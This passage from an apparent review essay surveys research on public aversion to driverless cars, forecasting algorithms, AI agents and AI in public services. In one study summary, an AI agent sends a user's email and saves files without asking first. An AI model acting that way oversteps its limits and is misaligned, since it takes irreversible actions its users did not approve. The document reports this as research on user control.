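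The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo vehicles and human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that results varied widely by city.

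| Comparison with human drivers | Fewer crashes | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's count, injury crashes | 82% | 5.6 |
| Institute's count, all cities | 68% | 3.2 |
| Phoenix | 76% | 4.2 |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 3.4 |
| San Francisco | 35% | 1.5 |

Waymo's own figure exceeds the safety ratios for injury that Liu and colleagues found in South Korea and China. The Institute's figure exceeds the Chinese ratio but not the Korean one, and the San Francisco figure falls short of both. Liu and colleagues did not survey Americans, so the comparison is rough.

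Regulators have not relied on safety statistics alone. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The incidents resemble Slovic and colleagues' invented accidents, which worried people because they took them as warnings. A car trying to get around a police roadblock vividly suggests a machine that humans can't stop, but it also gives people a reasonable basis for expecting a serious crash later.

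The public remains wary too. In February 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) found that 71% of 5,119 American adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be not at all comfortable. Living among the cars does not seem enough to change this. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reported that most residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, were still sceptical about the safety of driverless taxis in a survey from February to May.

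Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the difference between Waymo and human drivers was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, so they have apparently gained the most. If people knew these figures and cared only about expected harm, pedestrians should be especially keen on driverless cars.

### Disbelieving the figures or discounting them

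People may reject a safe driverless car because they don't believe it is safe, or because they believe it is but give its safety little weight. The taxi experiments suggest that people don't believe it. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) also suggests this, because malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation.

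Someone who mostly trusts Waymo's safety figure can still have reason to prefer a human driver. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the figure is right and the company's cars cause 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers, and a 20% chance that the figure is flawed and the cars cause five times as many. The expected rate is then 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 5, or about 1.14 times the human rate.

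Some doubt is also reasonable, because the 82% figure comes from the company that sells the rides. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. A San Franciscan who relies on the Institute's local figure will expect a far smaller improvement than the company advertises.

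The evidence for discounting is weaker. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners are uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. This could mean that people dislike the cars even when they accept that they are safe, but they may also be uncomfortable because they think today's cars are not yet as safe.

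In another poll by YouGov, 78% of Americans said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience, as did 85% of Britons. YouGov did not say in either question that the two taxis were equally safe, and large majorities in both countries said they had little or no trust in driverless taxis. The answers therefore do not show whether people believed the human was safer or simply preferred to have a human at the wheel.

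Zhang and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 American drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with driverless taxis and private cars. A passenger can't steer an automated train either, so lack of personal control is not enough to explain the unease. Trains do run on fixed tracks, though, so the machine has fewer decisions to make and fewer ways to go wrong.

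Riding in a driverless car may help people feel more comfortable in one. In Bishop's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. The first riders were probably bolder than other people to begin with. But if the ride itself reassured them, they may have learned that the car drives well or just got used to sitting in a car that nobody was driving.

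## Algorithm aversion and the effect of giving people control

People who have ridden in a driverless car tend to be more comfortable with the technology, but the main finding of research on algorithm aversion is that experience can also put people off a machine. Algorithm aversion is the preference for humans over equally good or better algorithms, where an algorithm is any formula or statistical model that turns evidence into a forecast or a decision. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes a softer form, where people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence about who performs better. The first cause it lists is a desire for agency.

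Forecasting experiments are well suited to studying that desire because researchers can measure the algorithm's accuracy exactly, pay people for accuracy, and vary how much control people have without changing the algorithm. But very little is at stake, usually a bonus of a few dollars.

### Seeing a better forecaster make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about each of a series of real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated how successful each student had turned out to be, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same estimates from the same facts.

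In the first round, three groups of participants went through 15 applicants and learned the true answer after each one. One group also saw their own estimates, another saw the model's, and the third saw both. A fourth group skipped this round. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would count for all ten forecasts in the second round, which paid $1 for each estimate within 5 percentiles of the truth.

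Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's estimates and $1.38 using their own, so those who chose their own gave up about 22% of the bonus. *An example data analysis*, which reanalyzes the original data, reports how many people in each group chose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how often they expected the model's estimates and their own to be accurate to within 5 percentiles.

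| Seen in the first round | Chose the model | Expected success rate, model | Expected success rate, self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 47% | 37% |
| Own estimates | 63% | 48% | 27% |
| Model's estimates | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 23% | 37% | 32% |

People's choices barely changed when they saw their own mistakes, but seeing the model's mistakes, which were smaller on average, cut the share who chose the model from almost two thirds to about a quarter. Across all five studies, the model did better than the human in the first round for 83% of the people who saw both perform.

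Two of the other studies used a task in which the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. A total of 1,446 people recruited online predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it, though the effect was weaker.

In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's estimates and those of an earlier participant, so their own forecasts would not count either way. Seeing the model err also made them less willing to choose it, so a wish to keep the decision for oneself can't be the whole explanation. But they were more willing overall to bet on the model than participants who would have had to give up their own estimates. That difference could reflect a desire for personal control, or just a high opinion of one's own judgement.

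According to the prediction reading, people avoid the model because they expect it to do worse. This fits participants who saw only the model's estimates, since on average they expected to beat it. The explanation is weaker for participants who saw both the model's estimates and their own, because 77% of them chose their own forecasts even though, on average, the group expected the model to succeed about 5 percentage points more often, a difference worth roughly 50 cents over ten forecasts.

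Most participants could have thought they would do better than the model even if the average doesn't show it, and they gave these figures only after making their choice. Individual confidence ratings avoid the problem with averages. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. This suggests that they cared about something besides accuracy, but it doesn't show how much, because they didn't expect to lose any accuracy by choosing the human.

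Some of the disappointment with the model was also reasonable. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and would have got about 2. Seeing the model's forecasts or their own roughly halved people's expectations of that forecaster, but only the model lost supporters as a result.

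People may forgive human errors more easily because they think humans learn. Participants rated themselves, or the other person, better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That was a poor reason to give a person a second chance here, because the second round gave no feedback to learn from.

### A small say over the forecast

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers. Participants estimated how 20 real high school students had scored on a standardised maths test, again as percentiles. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants had to commit to either the model's estimates or their own, but some could alter the model's estimates within limits.

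In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a different task, predicting how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour. The table shows the share of participants who chose the model in each case.

| Study | Changes allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up, Study 1 (288 people, laboratory) | None | 32% |
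| | Any change to 10 of the 20 estimates | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| Follow-up, Study 2 (816 people, online) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues (280 people, online) | None | 51% |
| | Up to 50 bicycles on each | 74% |

In all three studies, the option to adjust the model raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 points. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered in the second study. Letting people adjust the model by up to 2 percentiles added 21 points, and raising the limit to 10 percentiles added only 3 more. If people wanted to adjust the model only to correct its errors, the higher limit should have attracted more of them than it did. Adjustments of up to 2 percentiles could at best have cut the average error from 17.5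 to 15.5, and both errors earned the same 20-cent bonus. Adjustments of up to 10 percentiles could in principle have cut it to 7.5, which earned 40 cents.

With about 200 people in each group, the true difference between the smallest and largest allowances could be as much as 12 points, but most of the effect came from being able to adjust the estimates at all. On average, people did not use their full allowance. Those who could move an estimate by 2 percentiles moved it by 1.3, and those who could move it by 10 moved it by 5.

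This aversion resembles the fixed objection *k* more than a reaction to expected harm, because it mostly disappears once people have token control. It doesn't quite fit the imposition reading, though, since participants were free to refuse the model altogether. They seem to have minded being bound by an answer they could not change.

Another possibility is that participants overestimated what a small correction could do. Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in how accurate they considered the model or themselves. That counts against the idea that letting participants make changes improved their opinion of the model itself. But they may still have expected their adjustments to improve on it.

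A third study, with 818 people, comes closer to separating the effect of control from the effect of expected accuracy. The researchers first assigned people to use the model's estimates unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or to adjust them freely. Before learning how well they had done, people who could make changes were clearly more satisfied with the process than those who could not. They were only slightly more confident that it had performed well, and the difference was not statistically significant. Evidently, having no say can bother people even when they don't expect a much worse result.

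Being able to make changes also seemed to make people more willing to give up that control later. When participants chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had not. The researchers note that this comparison may be flawed, because people who had used the model unaltered had made no estimates of their own and so had never found out how inaccurate their estimates would be.

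The methods people chose for the second round produced very different errors, in percentiles:

- model with changes of up to 10 percentiles: 17.9
- model unaltered: 18.2
- model with unlimited changes: 20.3
- own estimates only: 24.5

Limited control therefore did not reduce accuracy, but unlimited control made the results somewhat worse. Participants chose their own groups, so part of the gap may come from differences between the people.

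People seem to want a say over advice from humans as well as from machines. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, the adviser was either the model or an earlier participant with no special expertise. The option to adjust the estimates by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose to use the model's estimates from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose to use the other person's from 21% to 41%. The option had about the same effect for both advisers, and the model was more popular with or without it. Some of the unease about AI that nobody can overrule may therefore be a general dislike of depending on anyone else's judgement.

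### Control compared with understanding

Lack of control is hard to tell apart from lack of understanding in a driverless car, but Bohlen and colleagues varied the two independently in their study of bicycle demand forecasts. Half the participants saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, raised or lowered the model's estimate. The other half learned nothing about how the model worked. All were told that the model's average error was about 80 bicycles, when average demand was 190.

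Among the 180 participants who had to choose, 64% of those who saw the charts picked the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant. The option to make changes had a much larger effect, which didn't depend on whether people had seen the charts.

This is good evidence that control matters in its own right, not just as a way to cope with a machine people don't understand. It is weaker evidence that understanding doesn't matter, because with a sample this size, the charts could have raised the model's share by as much as 18 points or lowered it by about 11. Bohlen and colleagues estimate they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. They also did not check whether participants had attended to the charts, which appeared before participants knew they would have to make a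 choice.

People who could not change the model's estimates had an average error of 128 bicycles, because many of them rejected the model and guessed. The error was 110 with limited changes and 100 with unlimited ones. Unlike in the maths task, people with unlimited freedom were no less accurate than those with limited freedom, but they had all seen the model's estimates, whereas people who rejected the model had not. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had seen its estimates. A person with the right information can sometimes correct a model, so wanting the power to do so isn't always irrational.

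### What people give up to keep the decision

People who value making a decision themselves should be willing to give up money for it, and participants in these experiments did earn less when they decided for themselves. In the admissions study, this cost them an average of 40 cents out of $1.78. In the larger airline study, which paid participants for a single forecast, it cost about 20 cents out of 49 cents.

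Many people did not knowingly accept these losses, because they expected to do better than the model. The more relevant measure is how much they expected to give up. In the admissions study, participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected to earn about $3.67 by using the model and $3.16 by using their own forecasts. By those figures, participants who chose their own forecasts gave up about 14% of the bonus they expected from the model. But the same doubts about averages apply, so this is only a rough guide to what the decision was worth to them.

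A cleaner method would be to pay people to give up the decision. Participants would first say how much they expected to earn from their own forecasts and from the algorithm's, then name the smallest payment for which they would let the algorithm decide. Suppose someone expects to earn $3 alone and $3.50 with the algorithm, but still wants an extra 20 cents to hand over the decision. Keeping the decision is worth 70 cents to them. Repeating this with another person in place of the algorithm would show how much of the 70 cents is due to the forecaster being an algorithm.

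### Aversion across 172 studies

The forecasting experiments cover a narrow range of tasks. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from 172 studies of how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to a human (*d* = −0.21). With an effect of that size, a random person judging the AI would respond more favourably than a random person judging the human about 44% of the time.

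The effects vary widely around the average. The true effect in a new study would probably fall between −1.20 and 0.78 (the prediction interval). Assuming a bell-shaped spread, about a third of true effects would favour the AI. Subgroup averages suggest some reasons for the variation.

| Group of effects | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 |
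| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 |
| Compared with a human expert | −0.27 |
| Compared with a non-expert | 0.01 |
| Transport | −0.80 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 |
| Published 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Published from 2020 | −0.12 |

People responded less favourably to AI with extensive autonomy, while the effect for limited autonomy could not be distinguished from zero. This is consistent with people disliking a loss of control, but researchers did not assign autonomy at random. They typically gave participants either an AI or a human at random, and the meta-analysis then compared studies of highly autonomous systems with other studies, which may differ in many ways besides autonomy.

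The kind of task probably explains little of the 0.23 gap. People are especially averse to AI in law and welfare, but these two areas supplied only 43 of the 440 effects. Even if all 43 involved highly autonomous systems, simple averages suggest that they would explain only about 0.03 of the gap. The human the AI was compared with could matter far more. Aversion disappeared when that person was a non-expert, which was the case for 83 effects, almost as many as the 86 for limited autonomy. If these two groups largely overlapped, the choice of human could explain the whole gap.

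Limited autonomy is also hard to interpret, because when a person remains in charge of the AI, participants are in effect comparing a human with AI help to a human without it. They may respond to the two similarly because they value the person's control, or because they expect the person to catch the AI's mistakes. Still, in the Corion experiments, which assigned autonomy at random, autonomy slightly increased perceived harm, so it is at least plausible that it has a small effect.

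Aversion also varied with the AI's performance. It was strongest when the AI performed worse than the human and not statistically significant when the AI performed better, as the prediction reading implies. Some aversion remained when they performed equally well, but as with the equally safe taxis, participants may not have believed what they read. Almost two thirds of the effects came from studies that Zehnle and colleagues could not classify by performance, and participants in many of these may have had to guess how good the AI was.

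Aversion to AI has declined greatly over time, most of all in judgements of qualities such as competence. In studies published from 2020, the average effect was 0.02 for these judgements, −0.17 for feelings and −0.19 for behaviour. People apparently came to rate AI as highly as humans while still liking it less and using it less. That gap is hard to explain by expected performance alone. However, the measures came from different studies, and someone can think an AI competent but still fear its rare failures.

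The studies in the meta-analysis came out in 2023 or earlier, so they largely predate AI agents. Most were also hypothetical. Only 52 of the 440 effects came from studies in which participants' choices had real consequences for them. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion tends to be smaller in more realistic studies.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. This conflicts less with algorithm aversion than it seems to, because almost two thirds of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also chose the model when they had not yet seen it make a mistake. People who receive advice can also decide how much of it to use, so they keep the control that participants in the first admissions study had to give up.

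Logg and colleagues point out that earlier results depended on the task. People preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, and people imagining themselves as patients were more likely to agree to an operation if a doctor recommended it than if a computer did. A friend may know your taste and a doctor may notice something unusual about you, so people could have both preferences because they expect machines to make more errors in these tasks, even if they don't dislike machines.

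Responsibility may also explain algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor who expects to be blamed for trusting a computer has good reason to avoid using one, even if it is accurate. Blame from others can't explain the forecasting experiments, where only the participant's own bonus was at stake, but some participants may have preferred losing money through their own mistake to losing it through a machine's.

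The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that distinguishes people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong preference for human advice when people have to decide. This fits the responsibility explanation, because a decision-maker has to answer for the result. It also fits the expected-harm explanation, because bad advice can hurt only someone who acts on it.

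### Aversion to advice and dread of a hazard

People who give up on a model after seeing it make a mistake behave a little like the people who read about the accidents Slovic and colleagues invented, because both groups treat a visible failure as a warning. But apart from a lack of control, algorithm aversion involves almost none of the characteristics that make up the dread factor. Participants in the forecasting experiments had agreed to take part, could reject the algorithm and stood to lose a few dollars at most. Nobody else could be hurt, and the researchers measured choices and confidence, not fear.

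That makes the adjustment experiments useful for studying control by itself, but it limits how far the results extend. A token amount of control may be enough when the worst outcome is a smaller bonus. Someone afraid of a runaway car would presumably care a great deal whether the brake could stop it or only slow it by 2%. The participants also held the control themselves, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people would be reassured if an engineer or a regulator had the same power.

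### Agents that act for their users

AI agents are more like a hazard than forecasting models are, because they can take actions that their users did not intend and cannot undo. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, most of whom viewed it positively. Each person considered nine everyday tasks from a list of 45, such as booking travel or managing money, and said how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task.

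People wanted the AI to do everything in only 15% of cases, and nothing in 16%. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), they were most willing to hand over travel (2.40) and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51). On a scale from 1 to 5, they trusted an AI agent (3.02) less than a human worker (3.41) or a team of the two (3.43).

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. With other factors held constant, each additional point of trust was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. The importance of trust fits the idea that people are reluctant to delegate because they expect the agent to make mistakes, but they could also distrust it because they dislike the idea of it acting alone. The survey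 had no questions about how likely a mistake was or how much damage it would do.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but a human stays involved or has the final say. One participant wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". When people described in their own words how the AI should do a task, they asked for help or collaboration in 66% of the answers that the researchers could classify, and asked the AI to carry out the work itself in 48%. They explicitly mentioned approval, review or some other form of control in only 9%. Some people may have assumed they would have the final say, but the answers don't show that most people were anxious to keep it.

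People may care more about being asked for approval once they have watched an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it five tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

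| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, although most thought the message itself was adequate. One acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret about what an agent did without permission rather than how well it did it.

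The ratings don't clearly separate the two, because the students also thought the agent had done worse on the email than on any other task. The schedule is a better example because the agent did fairly well on it, but 8 of the 20 students were surprised that it had also saved a file without telling them.

The students were much less concerned about approval for the assignment check than for the email, even though an error in the assignment check could have been more serious. Pochampally and colleagues suggest this was because the email reached another person and could not be taken back. The students could still check the assignment themselves before submitting it. They were reacting to lost control, but this was also sensible caution about harm, since a mistake is worse when nobody can correct it.

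The study is too small and its tasks differ in too many ways to tell these explanations apart. An experiment could do so by letting all users read and edit the email, then having the agent either send it at once or wait for a final click. Both groups would have the same chance to correct mistakes, so if people still minded when the agent didn't wait, they would be objecting to the lack of permission rather than the risk of a bad email.

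## Experiments on AI in public services that people cannot avoid

Public services are the clearest case of involuntary exposure to AI. The state usually has no competitor, it can enforce its decisions, and one agency's system can cover everybody who needs the service. The students who disliked how OpenClaw handled their email could stop using it, but a taxpayer can't take an assessment to a rival tax office, and a defendant can't ask a different court to decide on bail.

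People may object to AI in a benefits office because they dislike having no choice, expect the system to make mistakes, think it treats some groups unfairly, or distrust the government that runs it. Most experiments on public services vary several of these factors at once.

### Delegating to a state that delegates to a machine

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) based their experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* on principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) and cannot see everything the agent does. In a democracy, citizens are the ultimate principal. They delegate decisions to the state, which may now delegate some of them to an AI system. The theory normally assumes that agents pursue their own interests. An AI system has no intentions, but biased training data or a badly specified objective can still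 make it act contrary to what the principal wants.

A principal who delegates a task to an agent can usually check the work, overturn bad decisions or take the task back. Wuttke and colleagues argue that AI can make all three harder. Officials may not understand how the system reaches its decisions (assessability), citizens may have no practical way to challenge them (contestability), and an agency that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work may be unable to manage without the system (dependency). The researchers expect a "failure by success", in which faster services win support for AI, governments use more of it, and the public then turns against it as these problems become obvious.

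The researchers tested this on 1,198 people in the UK, a sample that resembled the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Everyone read three vignettes, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions, each in one of five randomly chosen versions. In the human version, officials or judges do the work slowly or inconsistently. In the benefits version, an AI system makes the process faster and more reliable. The other three versions repeat the benefits and add a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability. In the welfare vignette, the agency has laid off the officials who could have checked the AI (dependency), appeals go to the AI before any human sees them (contestability), or the developer refuses to disclose the system's rules (assessability).

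After each vignette, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and low contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and low assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

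Compared with the human version, the benefits version raised trust by 0.36 standard deviations, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.25. Adding any of the three problems raised the sense of lost control to between 0.84 and 0.89 standard deviations above the human version and lowered trust to between 0.3 and 0.4 below that version. About two thirds of the people who read about these problems wanted the state to use less AI.

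Wuttke and colleagues describe the effects as robust across all three services, but the evidence is weaker for welfare, where the benefits version did not significantly increase the sense of lost control, and dependency and low contestability did not significantly reduce trust compared with the human version. All three problems clearly increased the sense of lost control in every service, though.

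### Less control without more harm

The comparison between the human and benefits versions best separates control from expected harm. The AI in the benefits version does the job better than the humans do, so anyone who believed the description should have expected less harm from it. Participants still felt they had less control, which is evidence that people can feel a loss of control without expecting more harm.

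It is less clear that the loss worried participants, because their trust in government rose. However, one of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes quick and good decisions, so describing quicker and better decisions would naturally raise the score. Participants' views on how much AI the state should use are a better guide to their concern. The share who wanted more AI fell from 45% in the human version to 23% in the benefits version. Part of this fall presumably came from people who were satisfied with the AI that the state in the benefits version already used. But judging by the published models, the share who wanted less AI rose from about 17% to 28%, so some people seem to have become uneasy.

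One reason may be that readers inferred that the government would depend on AI. In a pre-test with 301 other people, even the benefits version made participants more likely to agree that the government could no longer function effectively without AI, though the description did not mention this dependence.

The questions about control were also broad. One asked whether "we are losing control" over important government decisions, and the other whether "anonymous forces" beyond the participant's control make decisions that affect their life. Neither measures whether a claimant can correct a mistake or whether an official can stop the system. The second question closely resembles the wording of one vignette, in which "an anonymous machine" makes the most important tax decisions, so participants who agreed may have been repeating what they had just read.

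The added paragraphs raised expected harm as well as reducing control. In the tax vignette on dependency, the AI makes systematic errors in self-employed people's returns and nobody can find the cause. In the welfare vignette on contestability, wrongly refused claimants suffer hardship and rarely get the decision corrected. The vignettes on assessability raise suspicions of bias. Any of these would give a person who cared only about expected harm good reason to lose trust.

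No version described a human service that was impossible to challenge or understand, though human services can be. Participants might have reacted just as badly to such a service. Citizens could not refuse the AI in any version, so the experiment compares reactions to different descriptions of a compulsory service and does not estimate how much the compulsion itself bothers people.

### Human involvement compared with accuracy

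In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two designs for a service, and researchers randomly vary several features of each design. The effect of a feature is how much it changes, on average, the probability that people choose a design. Accuracy is usually one of the features, so researchers can compare the effect of human involvement with the effect of fewer mistakes, which directly reduce expected harm.

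Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, reported an experiment from December 2019 in which British participants chose between systems for processing permits. The results cover 1,958 people who judged work visa systems and 1,921 who judged parking permit systems. For about half of the parking group, local officials had little discretion over who got a permit. For the rest, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected the chance that people would choose a system.

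| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Appeals become impossible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

Human involvement mattered much less than accuracy. In the visa task, giving a human 75% of the decision had about as much effect as making the algorithm 5 points more accurate. In the parking permit task, the effects of human involvement were not significant by the usual standard. In every task, the possibility of an appeal had at least twice the effect of human involvement, so people seem to have cared more about being able to correct a decision than about who made it.

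The experiment may understate the importance of human involvement because it did not test a system without a human. An administrator "processes the application" in every version, even when the algorithm makes 100% of the decision. The visa decisions also concerned other people rather than the participants, who would not need a visa to work in their own country.

The accuracy figures applied only to the algorithm, so someone trying to minimise mistakes should have given them less weight when a human made most of the decision. Participants gave them about the same weight. They seem to have judged each feature separately instead of working out how often the whole system would go wrong.

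In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024), about 9,000 Americans judged either decisions on whether to jail defendants before trial or decisions on bank loans. In one part of the experiment, they chose between a human and an algorithm whose performance figures came from the same random ranges, so the two were equally good on average. The human was 7.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen in the pretrial scenario and 4.3 points more likely in the loan scenario.

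In the pretrial scenario, the algorithm needed a crime rate among released defendants about 8 points below the human's to be equally popular. In the loan scenario, the preference for a human affected people's choices about as much as a one-point difference in the default rate. The stronger preference for humans in court would fit with lack of choice mattering, since defendants can't try another court the way borrowers can try another bank. But wrongly jailing someone is also worse than wrongly refusing a loan, which could also explain the difference, and participants judged both scenarios as onlookers.

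Participants' choices were related to their beliefs about the real world. In the pretrial scenario, people who thought human decision-makers were both fairer and better at keeping crime low chose the human 63% of the time. Those who thought the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Like the passengers in the equally safe taxis, some participants may not have believed the performance figures.

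But disbelief can't easily explain the overall preference for humans. In the loan scenario, 38% of people thought algorithms were better on both counts and 30% thought humans were, yet people still chose the human more often. Unless those who thought humans were better held their view much more strongly, people seem to have a small preference for humans that does not depend on performance.

### People who depend on the service

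Experiments on welfare find a similarly small preference for human decision-makers. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked people in the UK whether public servants or an AI program should decide claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Answers ran from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). When the AI was as fast and accurate as the public servants, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for public servants (*d* = −0.16).

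People were willing to give up some accuracy for speed. On average, British participants accepted a 5-point increase in wrongful rejections for each week the AI saved. In a sample chosen to resemble the American population, the figure was 2.4 points.

In every combination of speed and accuracy, benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 in the United States and 5.7 in the UK. In a third experiment, where Americans chose between two AI programs at a time, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while the two groups gave accuracy similar weight.

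Claimants are the people in these studies least able to avoid the system, so their greater reluctance fits the idea that involuntary exposure increases concern. But they also have more to lose from a wrong decision, and some may have had bad experiences with the agency. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, even when the researchers paid British participants for correct guesses. A survey of the general public could therefore miss much of the objection among people who have to use the service.

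Unlike in the permit study, the option to appeal did not make participants in the British experiment significantly more willing to accept AI, even though they believed it was available. Dong and colleagues had told these participants that claimants could seek redress if they felt a rejection was unfair. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the permit study often saw a system with appeals next to one without, which drew attention to the contrast.

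### Compulsory and optional AI

None of these public service experiments compared people randomly assigned to compulsory AI with people assigned to optional AI while keeping everything else the same. Any conclusion about the effect of choice itself is therefore an inference from experiments that varied something else, or from experiments outside public services. The public service experiments also didn't cover infrastructure, such as an AI system that manages a power grid, which a single household could hardly opt out of.

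The closest test is in recruitment. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between hiring systems. Some systems let applicants opt out and request a human evaluation from the start. The researchers varied this option independently of the error rate, the share of qualified applicants that the system wrongly rejected.

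| Change | Effect on being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | +27.2 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can opt out from the start | +12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

Among the job seekers, human involvement had almost as much effect as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds, whereas in the permit study it had less than a quarter of the effect of accuracy. The job seekers were judging systems that might assess them personally, and the alternative to a human was an AI that "decides alone". Either difference could explain why they cared more about human involvement.

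The opt-out also allows a rough test of the weighting and imposition readings. On the weighting reading, people weigh unchosen harm more heavily, so their objection to compulsory AI should triple when errors rise from 10% to 30%, and an opt-out should become much more valuable. On the imposition reading, people have a fixed objection to having AI imposed on them, so the value of the opt-out should stay the same. It changed little, probably by less than 3 percentage points, which is some of the best evidence for the imposition reading.

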